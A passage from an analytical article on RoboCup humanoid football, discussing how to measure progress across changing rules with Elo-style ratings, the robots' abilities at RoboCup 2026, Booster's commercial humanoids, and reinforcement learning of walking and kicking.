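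B-Human's robots learned the skills that humanoids had lacked, such as walking, kicking and getting up, through reinforcement learning, and the team trained a new network to detect the ball and the other players. Hasselbring and colleagues attribute their success to the older software together with the new walk and kick, "which made the existing software effective". Methods for teamwork had been ready for years before humanoids could walk well enough to use them. This matches the survey by Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, whose respondents ranked cooperation between robots only seventh in importance, well behind locomotion.

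B-Human could use the simulation results because they had been published, and could have done so even if the simulation leagues had already closed. By closing them, RoboCup loses later work of this kind. That loss will be small if humanoid teams can now study eleven-player football on their own robots or in the new simulator, but their regular matches still have far fewer players.

### What counts as progress after 2027

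AIhub's article *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026) described the match in Incheon as the first time that "a full complement of robots has competed". A year earlier, Ommer had called Small Size the only physical RoboCup football league with the full number of players. Small Size robots have wheels, so the two statements are compatible only if wheeled robots no longer count. When the federation ends a league, it changes which achievements people regard as steps towards the 2050 goal, without changing the goal itself.

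The change affects how fast RoboCup appears to be improving. Small Size robots drive at 4 metres a second, and B-Human's humanoids reach 2. The fastest football at RoboCup's international event would become slower in 2028, unless humanoids had caught up by then, while humanoid football would get faster every year from a low starting point.

Veloso says that in the early 2000s she tried to reword the goal so that robots would play alongside people by 2050 instead of beating them. Wheeled robots might have met that version, and the Middle Size champions were already playing against people every year. RoboCup kept the founders' wording, which requires humanoids, and in 2025 the trustees changed the leagues to fit it.

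## Measuring improvement when the rules keep changing

Titles and goals show which team was ahead of its rivals, as Team Osaka's record did, but not how well it played. In 2023 NimbRo, a team from the University of Bonn, won its semi-final in the AdultSize class for large humanoids 10–0 and the final 8–0. *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024) reports that the team scored 66 goals in nine matches, some of them in mixed teams, and conceded none. Only four teams had entered. Those scores could have come from excellent play against decent opponents or modest play against robots that kept falling over.

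Finishing places over many years are no easier to interpret. *Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* (2023) lists finishing places in the 3D Simulation League since 2008. UT Austin Villa, the University of Texas team, finished near the bottom in 2008, won its first title in 2011, was still champion in 2021, and came third in 2022 and 2023. The list can't show whether the team's program got worse after 2021 or only improved more slowly than its rivals' programs.

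### Goals and points from year to year

Gerndt and colleagues looked at average goals per match in the Humanoid League. They expected the average to rise as the robots improved and to drop whenever the committee made the game harder, but found only a weak link with rule changes. The TeenSize average fell in 2011 when the field got bigger, but the KidSize average rose slightly after the same change in 2014. When both goals became yellow in 2013, the TeenSize average fell again, while the KidSize average barely moved.

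Their explanation for 2013 is that KidSize teams, which had less experience, scored fewer proper goals but more own goals. They could not check this because nobody had recorded own goals separately.

Better records would not have solved the main problem, which is that good attackers raise the average number of goals per match and good defenders lower it. In *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League*, Prokopenko, Wang and colleagues (2017) ran about 1,000 matches for each pairing of champions from different years. Matches between the 2011 and 2015 champions averaged 6.9 goals, while those between the 2015 and 2016 champions, a stronger pair, averaged 3.2.

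RoboCup@Home, the contest for household robots, awards points for tasks. Matamoros, Seib and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven years of it, drawing on their own experience as competitors and referees. They concluded that comparing scores directly could not show overall progress, because the organisers change the rules, points and difficulty every year and referees' standards vary. For example, the best score in the manipulation tests fell from 42.5% of the maximum in 2015 to 26.3% in 2016. In 2017, when robots had to store groceries or set a table, no team got above 6%. The tasks had become harder, but the reviewers also thought some teams had gone back to basic grasping, and the scores don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

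Organisers can also stop scoring skills once robots have mastered them. For example, they stopped awarding points for driving from one room to another after 2014.

Converting scores to percentages of the maximum doesn't make different years much easier to compare. Matamoros, Seib and Paulus (2019) did this for the top five teams from 2009 to 2018 in *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home*. The percentages rose in 2016, then fell in 2017 to one of the lowest levels in the league's history. That year, the organisers raised the difficulty and split the league in three, and experienced teams moved to the new divisions.

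### Playing against unchanged opponents

A better method is to have new teams play old ones. This requires old programs that still run and a simulator that treats old and new programs alike. The 2D Simulation League has had both for long periods, because teams release their programs after each tournament, and from 2003 to 2007 and again from 2010 the organisers only fixed bugs in the match server. At other times they added features. *On the Progress of Soccer Simulation Leagues* (Akiyama, Dorer and Lau) describes several, including tackles and limits on stamina. A program written before such a change can't use the new abilities or defend against them.

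*On Progress in RoboCup* (Gabel and Riedmiller, 2011) compared programs from 2003 to 2007. The best programs of 2003 won 8% of their matches against those of the other years, while the best of 2007 won 72%. *Progress in RoboCup Revisited* (Gabel, Falkenberg and Godehardt) repeated the study for 2010 to 2015, using the four semi-finalists from each year, 24 programs in all. Each pair played at least 50 times, for a total of more than 17,000 matches, or about 120 days of football.

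The later programs scored more and conceded less. The 2015 programs took about 80% of the points in their matches against the 2010 programs. But progress was uneven, and the 2014 and 2015 programs split the points almost equally, 49.7 to 50.3.

This method could go wrong if teams prepared mainly for last year's finalists, because they would then beat recent opponents but might struggle against older ones with a different style. Gabel and colleagues checked for this by tracking each program's results as it aged. On average a program lost 10 to 20% of its strength a year, and they found no sign that old programs recovered. They also included a program from Brainstormers, the German team that had led the league from 2003 to 2007 and had since stopped competing. Its results against newer teams also declined slowly.

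The league then used the method at its 2016 tournament in Leipzig. All 18 teams played one match against the unchanged 2015 champion, WrightEagle of China, and only the two eventual finalists beat it. Prokopenko and colleagues then played 1,000 matches between WrightEagle and each of the top eight teams. The finalists won by an average of 0.4 goals, and the other six lost by an average of at least 2.2. So the best teams had improved in a year, but most of the field was still well behind the previous champion.

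The repeated matches also show that a single result is a poor measure of the difference between two teams. Shiraz, an Iranian team, lost only 3–2 to WrightEagle in Leipzig, but its average score in the repeated matches was a 4.0–0.8 loss.

Prokopenko and colleagues describe RoboCup's simulation leagues as arguably the only ones where such a comparison is possible. Old robots wear out, and somebody would have to store, repair and transport them. The Standard Platform League had a partial way round this, because its teams used the same robot and B-Human published its code. In principle, an old release of that code on current robots could have served as a common opponent, but somebody would have had to adapt it to each new version of the NAO and each change in the field.

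### Turning results into a rating

Results against a common opponent become easier to compare on a single scale. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the usual one for chess. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give a share of 50%. To go from a result to a rating difference, we turn the formula round:

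d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

Suppose a new program takes 76% of the points against last year's unchanged champion. Then E / (1 − E) is 0.76 / 0.24, or about 3.17. The base-10 logarithm of 3.17 is 0.50, and multiplying that by 400 shows that the new program is about 200 Elo points stronger.

More matches make the estimate much more precise. At 76%, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 90 points after 20 matches and about 13 after 1,000. Even 20 matches would be a lot for a team at a physical tournament.

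If each year's champion takes 76% of the points against the previous one, the rating gains add up to 400 after two years and 800 after four. The formula then predicts that the newest program would take 99% of the points against the champion from four years earlier. The same arithmetic gives the following steps for the two simulation studies.

| Later year against the year before | Later year's share of points | Elo difference |
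|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 74.1% | 183 |
| 2005 | 84.2% | 291 |
| 2006 | 72.6% | 169 |
| 2007 | 58.0% | 56 |
| 2011 | 66.1% | 116 |
| 2012 | 55.9% | 41 |
| 2013 | 56.1% | 43 |
| 2014 | 66.3% | 118 |
| 2015 | 50.3% | 2 |

The programs gained about 700 points in the four years to 2007, but only about 320 in the five years to 2015. Gabel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to saturation, since the second period started from a much more mature level of play. Competition had also narrowed. Teams from ten institutions reached the semi-finals in the first period's five years of competition, but teams from only eight did in the second period's six. The share of all points taken by the two most successful institutions rose from half to 68%.

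These ratings are approximate because Gabel and colleagues counted three points for a win and one for a draw, as football does, while Elo counts a draw as half a win. The two methods differ more when results are one-sided. In *UT Austin Villa*, MacAlpine and Stone (2016) report that their 3D program won 888 of 1,000 matches against the runner-up, drew 109 and lost 3. That is a lead of about 490 rating points by Elo's counting and about 550 by football's.

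The formula stops working when one team wins every match. The same program won all 1,000 matches against each of four other teams, and a share of 100% corresponds to an infinite rating difference. A common opponent is therefore useful only while it still wins or draws occasionally. After that, a newer program has to replace it, and the weakest and strongest programs can be compared only through the ones in between.

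### When the steps don't add up

Adding up yearly steps assumes that strength is a single quantity. This assumption can be checked for 2010 to 2015, because the programs from the first and last years also played each other. The five steps add up to 320 rating points, which implies that the 2015 programs should take 86% of the match points against those of 2010. They took about 80%, which corresponds to only 240 rating points. Part of the gap may come from teams preparing for recent opponents, and part may come from averaging, since each year's figure combines four programs of very different strength.

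A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, causes a much larger error because no set of ratings can fit all three results. For the 2014 paper *Simulation leagues*, David Budden and colleagues had each pair of the eight best 2D teams of 2013 play about 1,000 matches, and the results contain such a cycle. The table converts the paper's averages to Elo's scoring.

| Pairing | First team's share | Elo difference |
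|---|---|---|
| Yushan against Oxsy | 57% | +46 |
| Oxsy against Cyrus | 76% | +196 |
| Yushan against Cyrus, predicted from the rows above | 80% | +242 |
| Yushan against Cyrus, as played | 35% | −104 |

Someone who knew only the first two results would expect Yushan to beat Cyrus easily, but it usually lost. That expectation is off by about 350 points, more than the total gain from 2010 to 2015.

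Cycles also occur between champions from different years. In matches run by Prokopenko and colleagues, WrightEagle's 2013 program beat the 2012 champion, HELIOS of Japan, by an average of 1.9 goals to 0.9. HELIOS beat WrightEagle's 2011 program by 2.6 to 1.8, but the 2011 program beat the 2013 one by 3.2 to 2.9. The published ranking puts all six champions from 2011 to 2016 in chronological order, partly because the method rounds average scores to whole goals. Rounding turned the 2011 program's win over the 2013 program into a 3–3 draw.

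MacAlpine and Stone found no cycles among the nine teams in the 2016 3D league, where each team beat every team ranked below it. Checking for cycles requires playing all the pairings instead of only the consecutive ones. In simulation this takes only computer time, as long as the old programs still run. But the 3D league moved to a new simulator for 2026, so an old champion would have to be rebuilt to play there, and it would no longer be an unchanged opponent.

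### Measuring the robot instead of the match

Leagues with physical robots can measure speed and kicking distance, as the Humanoid League planned to do in its 2020 roadmap. Speeds from different years are comparable only if the surface, the start and the length of the run stay the same. A robot that was slower in 2015 than in 2014 may have slowed only because it moved from carpet to artificial grass.

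Kick distance needs similar care, because a robot's longest kick and its most accurate one may be very different. MacAlpine, Hanna and colleagues (2015), in *UT Austin Villa*, measured both distance and accuracy. Their simulated robots had four kicks in 2014, which went about 5, 15, 15 and 20 metres. For 2015 they trained 13 new ones, for every whole number of metres from 3 to 15, so that a robot could place the ball within half a metre of any target in that range. This is an obvious improvement that can be seen without an opponent.

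Falls and playing time are harder to measure. Longer matches or a more crowded pitch increase the number of falls per match, so falls per minute of play would be a better measure, with falls after collisions counted separately. The 2020 roadmap already contained a useful measure of playing time, the time a robot plays without human help. Match length is a poor substitute because a committee may leave it unchanged for years while the robots improve.

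Tests of single skills also help locate faults. Robots at RoboCup@Home had so much trouble with spoken commands that the organisers began testing speech recognition separately. According to Matamoros and colleagues, the technical committee concluded from the results that the robots recognised the words well enough but failed to interpret them. A total score for a household task would not have shown this.

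A better skill doesn't always produce better play, even when passes and possession increase. In 2016 MacAlpine and Stone tested kicks that let a robot strike the ball sideways or backwards without first walking round it. With these kicks, the team attempted 15.8 passes a match instead of 13.0 and had the ball 59.8% of the time instead of 56.7%. But its average winning margin fell from 5.5 goals to 3.8, because robots passed when they should have shot.

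### Better tournaments

Organisers can also make the tournament itself more reliable. Gabel and colleagues replayed each 2D final 100 times with the original programs. HELIOS won the 2010 title but only 19 of the replays, while the runner-up, WrightEagle, won 67. The replays gave much stronger support to WrightEagle's 2014 title, with 82 wins.

Budden and colleagues measured how closely a tournament's ranking matches the true order of the teams, which they based on their 1,000 matches per pair. For each team, they took the difference between its true place and its place in the tournament, then added up the eight differences. In 2012, for example, Yushan was the third-best team but finished seventh, which adds four to the total. A perfect ranking scores 0, and eight teams in random order would score 21 on average.

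| Format for the top eight | Matches | Error, 2012 teams | Error, 2013 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in 2012: groups, semi-finals and placing matches | 20 | 12 | – |
| Used in 2013: out after two defeats, plus placing matches | 16 | – | 12 |
| Proposed: everyone plays everyone, then four placing matches | 32 | 4 | 6 |

By this measure, the official rankings were a little closer to random than to correct, but the figures for the proposed format look better than they should. At the real tournaments, 10 of the 28 pairs never met in 2012 and 13 never met in 2013. Budden and colleagues filled those gaps with averages from the 1,000 matches, which also determined the true order. Their other test is more convincing. They simulated 10,000 tournaments in each format by drawing random results from the recorded matches, and the proposed format came out best for both sets of teams.

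The league adopted the format for 2014, and the group's follow-up paper, also called *Simulation leagues*, reported an error of 4 for that year. In 2016, after semi-finals had returned, Prokopenko and colleagues calculated an error of 8 by a slightly different method.

The true order of the teams depends on how their results are combined. Budden's group had tried both adding up average points and rounding average scores to whole goals. Prokopenko and colleagues prefer rounding, because adding up average points gives two evenly matched attacking teams more than two evenly matched defensive ones. A match between equals averages about 1.2 points each if goals are rare and nearly 1.4 if both sides average three goals. But rounding throws away small differences. In 2016 HELIOS outscored the champion, Gliders of Australia, by an average of 0.4 goals to 0.3 over about 4,000 matches. After rounding,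 this counted as a goalless draw, and Gliders ranked first on goal difference, by one goal. Prokopenko and Wang had worked on Gliders. Their objection to adding up average points still holds, but the top two were too close for either method to settle the order.

The proposed format takes longer, since the final stage needs 32 matches instead of 16 or 20. The 2D league can run two matches at once and finish within two days. Physical robots need repairs and fresh batteries between matches, so the same schedule would be much harder for them.

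### Competitions as experiments

The follow-up *Simulation leagues* paper argues more broadly that researchers can use the simulation leagues for replicable experiments. Robots are expensive, and their performance changes with conditions such as motor temperature and lighting. Other groups often can't repeat a result because they don't own the same machine. A simulated league avoids these problems, and its published programs let anyone rerun the matches.

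The Texas team won all 19 of its matches at the 2015 tournament, scoring 87 goals and conceding 1, but MacAlpine and colleagues did not think 19 matches were enough to prove it was the best. They played 1,000 matches against each of the other 11 teams and lost 7 of the 11,000. They also removed one feature of the program at a time, much as Sahota and Mackworth had done with toy cars. Without its rehearsed moves for kick-offs and corners, the program lost to the full version by an average of 1.5 goals. Removing the 13 new kicks made little difference, and the program did slightly better without them against the third-placed team.

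Physical competitions can copy some of this. RoboCup@Home did so in 2014, when it introduced repeated attempts and tests of single abilities to reduce the effect of luck. A league could also run the same few tests under the same conditions every year, even as its other rules change. It would have to record every attempt, including failures. The Humanoid Soccer League's new fitness tests could become such a series if the organisers keep them fixed.

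An experiment needs fixed conditions, but fixed rules also cause problems. In 2014 the Texas team found that one robot could tap the ball at kick-off and a second could immediately shoot it into the goal. The 3D league changed the rule for 2015 to keep matches from becoming kick-off contests. If it had kept the old rule to keep results comparable, a rising rating might have shown only that teams were copying the trick. Gabel and colleagues faced the same choice in the 2D league. They recommended freezing the simulator for a few years at a time, but also suggested adding balls that leave the ground, partly because the existing game had become saturated.

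The 2050 goal helps with these decisions because it gives a reason to prefer one change to another. Allowing balls to fly and closing a loophole at kick-off both bring the game closer to human football. The goal also provides a comparison with human teams, which the ratings lack. A gain of 320 points over the programs of 2010 does not show how far any of them is from a human team, because no human team has been rated on that scale.

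Human opponents would also test how well the robots cope when the other side adapts, which an unchanged program can't do. At RoboCup 2001, the organisers secretly changed the 2D simulator so that players ran at half speed in the upper half of the pitch. Spectators could see what was wrong, but Prokopenko and colleagues report that none of the programs diagnosed it. World champions would notice a weakness like that within minutes and exploit it for the rest of the match.

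## What the robots could do in 2026, and why they improved

People beat the champion humanoids in a friendly match at RoboCup 2025, but without a known score, the match can't show how far behind the robots were. The robots' matches against each other and their physical abilities are better evidence, and both changed quickly between 2024 and 2026.

### Three seasons of matches

In 2024 the largest humanoids played two a side, with a handler walking behind each robot to catch it. A year later in Salvador, they played three a side and no longer had a handler each, the trustee Alessandra Rossi told AIhub. She said some commercial robots now walked so fast that they were almost running.

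HTWK Leipzig (2025), a university of applied sciences, reports that it entered two teams in the 2025 RoboCup. One had worked since April with the K1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Booster Robotics, and won the KidSize final 11–0 in July. The other used NAOs, which the university had worked with for sixteen years, and lost in the quarter-finals of the Standard Platform League. The K1 team did better after only three months with its robot, though the comparison is rough because the two teams faced different opponents.

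Booster's robots then won all three divisions of the merged league in 2026. The table combines the placings from AIhub with the robots named in The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026).

| Division | Champion | Runner-up | Champion's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Invic, Wuhan University | Hamburg Bit-Bots | Booster K1 Air |
| Middle | B-Human, Bremen | HTWK Robots, Leipzig | Booster K1 |
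| Large | Hephaestus, Tsinghua University | Mountain&Sea, China Agricultural University | Booster T1 |

B-Human scored 73 goals in its eight matches and conceded three. The Large Division final was closer. Tsinghua University (2026) reports that it was 1–1 at half-time and that Hephaestus won 6–2. In August B-Human also won both football competitions at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where it beat one opponent 24–0.

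Such scores mainly show how far apart the teams were. All the Middle Division teams used the same robot, according to DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026), so B-Human's lead came from its software. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, runs B-Human with the University of Bremen. Many teams had owned their robots for less than six months, as Hasselbring and colleagues point out, and probably still had much to fix.

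The University of Texas at Austin team finished fourth of 22 in the Large Division, and its problems give an idea of the general standard. The team reports that its striker took so long to line up shots that defenders had time to block them. The robots also struggled to find the ball on a pitch larger than their practice field. At free kicks, the program repeatedly tried to pass to a teammate when none was on the field.

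### The eleven-a-side match

B-Human beat HTWK Robots 4–0 in their eleven-a-side match on 5 July 2026, after the official competition. RoboCup announced that two "full-sized humanoid robot teams" had never played each other before. This is true only if "full-sized" refers to the number of players rather than the size of the robots. The robots were K1s, which are 95 cm tall according to Electronics For You (2026), and much larger robots had been playing each other for years in the AdultSize class. Smith evidently took "full-sized" to mean the number of players, since she writes of a full complement of robots.

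The pitch was also small, at 22 by 14 m, or 308 square metres, which is about 4% of the area of a 105 by 68 m pitch. Each robot had 14 square metres on average, compared with about 325 for a human player. The robots' height explains only part of the difference. A human pitch scaled down in proportion to a 95 cm player, assuming a typical footballer is 180 cm tall, would still measure about 55 by 36 m, more than six times the area used in Incheon.

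DFKI says the match lasted one half but doesn't give the minutes, while Electronics For You says it lasted 45 minutes. The 45-minute figure may come from human football, since a half in RoboCup's regular matches lasts ten minutes.

Hasselbring and colleagues report that B-Human's robots learned their movements through deep reinforcement learning, but that people wrote the rules that decide when to pass. This contradicts Electronics For You, which also credits the passing to deep reinforcement learning. For each teammate, the robot with the ball estimates the chance that a pass will arrive and the chance that the teammate would then score, and multiplies the two. If a direct shot has a 20% chance of going in, and a teammate with a 40% chance of scoring would receive a pass 80% of the time, passing gives a 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% chance of a goal, so the robot passes.

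The match did show that the software and the robots could handle 22 players at once. B-Human's regular matches that year had at most five robots a side. The team played a second eleven-a-side demonstration in Beijing the following month.

### How far the robots are from human football

The table compares the best figures for B-Human's robots in 2026 with rough figures for professional men.

| | Robots, 2026 | Professional footballers |
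|---|---|---|
| Height | 95 cm (K1) | About 180 cm |
| Top speed | 2 m/s | Over 8 m/s |
| Fast shot | 10 m/s | About 30 m/s |
| Largest pitch | 22 × 14 m | 105 × 68 m |
| Match length | 20 or 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Ball in the air | Can lift it, can't yet play it | Headers, volleys, long passes |

The Large Division is meant for adult-sized robots and allows heights up to 190 cm, and robots larger than the T1 were available. Its top three teams nevertheless all used the T1, according to AAP's *Booster Robotics' Humanoid Robots Claim All Championship Titles at RoboCup 2026* (2026), a release from the manufacturer. The T1 is 1.2 m tall, about the height of a seven-year-old, and weighs 30 kg, according to The Star's *China’s science tech sector maturing rapidly amid incentives* (2025). It could play in the Middle Division if it weighed 5 kg less.

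A speed of 2 m/s would pass three of the five speed thresholds in the Humanoid League's 2020 roadmap, but it is a quarter of a footballer's sprint speed. Such a robot needs at least five seconds to reach a ball 10 m away, and a professional can run 30 m in that time. *Team Description for RoboCup 2026* (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower speed, 1.5 m/s, for walking to the ball and kicking it. Humanoids have already beaten the human half-marathon record, as The Next Web notes, but a runner doesn't have to control a ball or stop for an opponent.

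Shots are weaker and less accurate. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) cites the strongest published shooting result for a full-size humanoid. The ball left at up to 13.1 m/s and missed its target by an average of 0.73 m from 3 m away. If the miss grows in proportion to distance, a shot from the penalty spot would miss by about 2.7 m on average. Each goalpost is 3.7 m from the middle of the goal, so a robot aiming for a corner would often miss the goal.

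The robots have only begun to play the ball in the air, as human footballers do. B-Human can kick the ball up to a metre high. In early 2026, Röfer and colleagues planned to have robots that could track a ball in flight in time for Incheon, an ability that matters most to the goalkeeper. After the season, Hasselbring and colleagues still listed tracking and playing flying balls first among future work. The kicking network has an input for the ball's height, but the team always sets it to zero, according to B-Human's *RL Walking and Kicking*.

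The robots also have less information about the match than a person would. B-Human's robots could not reliably detect the goals, so each robot worked out where they were from the lines on the pitch and its own position. It got its teammates' positions mostly from their radio messages. It kept track only of opponents it had seen recently, because the robots did not share opponents' positions.

Contact with people is the hardest part to measure. B-Human's *Handling the Robots* treats the whole space up to the robot's height as a danger zone that no one's hands, arms or head may enter. Fingers caught in the robot's lower legs can be badly injured or lost. A person who stays upright is much safer, and the instructions compare a robot bumping into someone's leg to contact with a small child. But a player who slides in for a tackle, or a goalkeeper who dives at a striker's feet, would break these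 rules.

Whiteman and He report in *China's robot sports craze could eventually put humanoids in homes* that at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, one robot ran into a human operator and another turned sharply and hit the referees' seats. DW describes football matches there in which robots repeatedly crashed into each other and fell. Stronger kicks also add danger. The Next Web mentions a video of a T1 shooting a penalty through a wall, though it warns that companies select such clips carefully. It also mentions that robots have injured bystanders at other events.

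The Next Web concludes that the hard problem is now the robots' brains and no longer their bodies. That is fair for matches between identical robots. But against people, even a robot with perfect judgement would reach nearly every loose ball late, so the body remains a large part of the problem.

### Robots that teams can buy

In 2002 only one Humanoid League team, Joitech, used a commercial robot, Fujitsu's HOAP. Baltes and colleagues put its price at about 150,000 dollars, and it needed a separate computer to process its camera images. The technical committee wanted teams to explore their own designs, so it gave commercial robots a "performance factor" of 20%. The value of a goal was divided by one plus this factor, so a goal from a commercial robot was worth 1/1.2, or about 83%, of a goal from a home-made one. Remotely controlled robots had a factor of 100%, which halved the value of their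 goals.

Few teams could have bought a good robot anyway. In 2003 a Sony representative told researchers that Qrio, the company's small humanoid, would cost about as much as a Ferrari. Several had wanted to order one immediately when he first said it would cost about as much as a car.

This changed in 2011, when the Korean company Robotis introduced DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid it had developed with Dennis Hong of Virginia Tech. It could already walk, kick and get up when delivered. By 2014 half of the teams that applied to play in KidSize used DARwIn-OP or a robot based on it. Teams that had spent years building their own robots thought this was unfair, while others argued that only a robot's performance should matter. The committee compromised by requiring buyers to explain what they had improved.

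Booster repeated the change on a larger scale. Liu and Wei (2026), in *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, count 38 teams on Booster robots in Incheon, up from five a year earlier. The total number of humanoid teams is less certain, because Booster's release gives 59, B-Human (2026) lists 57 registrations, and the official results contain 56. By any of these counts, about two thirds of the teams used Booster robots. Prices also fell. In October 2025 Booster launched a child-sized model from 29,900 yuan (about 4,200 dollars), under 3% of the HOAP's price even before adjusting for inflation.

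Baltes and colleagues suggested in 2014 that an affordable large robot would make it easier to play in the larger classes. The Large Division has since grown to 22 teams, which supports their prediction, although part of the growth came from the merger. The league once penalised commercial robots, but it now gives an award for the best customised humanoid, which went to the Korean team HERoEHS in 2026.

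Booster's clean sweep is weaker evidence of better robots than it sounds. Every team in the Middle Division used a Booster robot, so Booster was certain to win there. HTWK Robots' results are more informative. The team won the 2025 final 11–0, when few rivals had a Booster robot, and lost the 2026 final 6–0 to a team with the same robot. Buying the robot gave a large advantage only until other teams had it too.

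Fall resistance may matter as much as price. In 2024 Rossi and colleagues still listed building robots that could survive a fall as an open problem, and robots had handlers largely for that reason. A robot that can fall without breaking can play without a handler, and its team can test it much harder between matches.

### Learning to move in simulation

Until recently, most RoboCup teams programmed their robots to calculate how to walk. A common method plans steps that keep the zero moment point, roughly the point where the ground pushes back on the robot, inside the area covered by its feet, and uses the sensors to correct small errors. Rossi and colleagues explain that this worked well on mostly flat artificial grass, but did not let the robots run, jump or stand up. For kicking and getting up, teams usually recorded a series of poses and replayed them, so a kick followed the same motion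 even if the ball had rolled a few centimetres since the robot started.

Reinforcement learning replaces these calculations and recordings with a neural network, known as a policy, that learns through trial and reward. B-Human's walking policy works like this:

1. A simulator runs many copies of the robot at the same time. B-Human begins with about 1,000.
2. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the direction of gravity relative to the robot's torso, its rotation, the position and speed of its joints, and the walking speed that the rest of the software has requested. It also receives readings from the last fifth of a second.
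3. The policy answers with a target position for each of the 12 joints (13 on the T1) and a small adjustment to the rhythm of the steps.
4. The training program rewards behaviour such as moving at the requested speed without falling, and changes the network slightly so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.
5. After many repetitions, the team copies the finished network to the real robot.

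The reward for kicking has to describe a good kick. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) rewards the part of the ball's velocity that points towards the goal. For a ball that leaves at speed *v* and at an angle *θ* to the goal, that part is

*v* cos *θ*

A kick at 10 m/s straight at the goal gives 10, while the same kick 60 degrees off target gives 5. The method also weights the reward by the ball's speed, which favours harder kicks, and gives the robot a point for each moment it keeps the ball in view. When the ball leaves the simulated pitch, the program places it somewhere else, and the robot has to find it, walk up and kick again.

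B-Human's kicking policy covers the whole sequence from approach to shot. The rest of the software gives it the ball's position, the direction to kick and the ball speed to aim for. That software can also specify the hardest or the quickest possible kick. The policy receives the ball's position every 20 milliseconds, so it can adjust the robot's steps while the ball rolls. A second version, trained for softer kicks of up to 5 m, takes free kicks and kick-offs.

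Some groups also use recordings of people. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) adapted clips of human movement to the robot's proportions and trained a second network to distinguish these clips from the robot's own movements. The robot earned extra reward when that network classified its movements as human. This taught it to kick with the arch of the foot, which touches more of the ball than the toe does, giving better control.

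The difficult step is moving a policy from the simulator to the real robot, because the policy can learn to exploit mistakes in the simulated physics. Röfer and colleagues had to work around faults in Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator, including incorrect floor friction and faulty contact between the ball and the soles of the feet. B-Human also found that adding realistic friction and damping to the simulated joints made the robots stamp less when they walked.

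RoboCup's humanoid teams were late to adopt these methods. DeepMind researchers had already trained a miniature humanoid with 20 joints to play one against one. They taught it separate skills, such as getting up and scoring, then let it improve by playing against copies of itself. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, a student thesis finished in April 2023, stated that no Humanoid League team had yet managed to control a physical robot this way. The student ran 4,096 simulated robots at once and got good kicks and walks in simulation, but could not transfer them to his own robot. In June 2025, Booster's *Booster Gym* gave T1 owners a free training program that had already worked on that robot. According to DFKI, every team in the Middle Division used learned movements by July 2026.

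The robots also got better at standing up after a fall. Tsinghua University says that its robots used to need nearly ten seconds and often failed if they landed awkwardly. After training that started with easy simulated cases and moved on to harder ones, they needed less than three seconds and almost always succeeded. In a twenty-minute match with many falls, this saves a lot of playing time.

The new bodies and the new training methods arrived together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. HTWK Robots' success in 2025 is the best evidence that the body mattered. According to *HTWK Robots* (Tilgner, Seering and colleagues, 2026), the team had been using Booster's walking and ball-detection software and planned to train its own for 2026. But Booster's software presumably used learned walking too, so HTWK's students bought a body and a trained policy together. The paper's praise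 for the robots also carries somewhat less weight because its first author lists Booster as his affiliation.

B-Human's results show that training matters even when all teams use the same robot. DFKI attributes the "decisive advantage" to B-Human developing its own motions for running, shooting and getting up, while many rivals used the manufacturer's. This is probably only part of the reason, because B-Human also had better teamwork software. Nobody has reported matches between two versions of B-Human's team that differ only in their walking policy.

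### Did the goal produce the progress?

RoboCup may have caused some of this improvement, or it may only have been where people noticed improvement that came from elsewhere. The links between Tsinghua's team and Booster are the best evidence that it was a cause.

Graduates of the Tsinghua team appear to have founded Booster, the company that now supplies its robots. Tsinghua University says that the team's graduates founded its supplier but does not name the company. Liu and Wei identify the team's robot as Booster's T1. Zhao Mingguo founded the team in 2004. Cheng Hao, who started Booster in 2023, studied under him, according to RoboCup Asia-Pacific's *Booster Robotics*. The Wire China reports that Cheng founded the company with members of the university department that runs the team.

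RoboCup Asia-Pacific's profile also says that many of Booster's core staff had competed in the Humanoid League, and that the company designed the T1 for robot football and followed RoboCup's standards. Booster was describing itself to RoboCup teams, its potential customers, so it had reason to stress the connection. Whiteman and He, who interviewed Cheng for CNN, instead report that Tesla's first humanoid and OpenAI's GPT-4 inspired him. Before Booster, Cheng had sold a calendar company to ByteDance and managed a product there. Both accounts can be true. RoboCup probably gave him the expertise and the colleagues, while events outside it convinced him that 2023 was the time to start a humanoid company.

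Code and robots also moved between RoboCup and the outside world. B-Human and HTWK Robots built their training programs on Booster Gym and have published their versions. The DeepMind researchers used a later robot from Robotis, the maker of DARwIn-OP. That line of robots evolved partly around RoboCup, and it helped DeepMind develop methods that RoboCup teams later adopted. RoboCup also trains students. More than 170 have worked on B-Human since 2009, and Röfer and colleagues count 50 theses on related subjects.

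But much of what changed between 2024 and 2026 came from outside RoboCup. Nvidia built the simulator in which B-Human trains its robots, and the 2023 thesis took its main example of successful learned walking from a four-legged robot. RoboCup's teams had no working example on a physical humanoid in 2023, which they would have had if they had been driving this research.

RoboCup's budgets are also tiny compared with the money spent on humanoids. China's government named robotics one of ten priority industries in 2015, and in 2021 it published a five-year robotics plan that included subsidies, tax cuts for research and easier loans. The country now has more than 150 humanoid companies, and The Next Web estimates that it shipped about 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025. Most of that market has little to do with football. For example, Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's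 robot momentum* (2026) describes Galbot's sorting robots working in nearly 100 pharmacies.

Booster had backing from a commercial bank and a state-owned fund. It announced more than 14 million dollars in new investment two days after winning the 2025 title. Investors rarely negotiate a funding round in two days, so the new investors had probably decided before the final.

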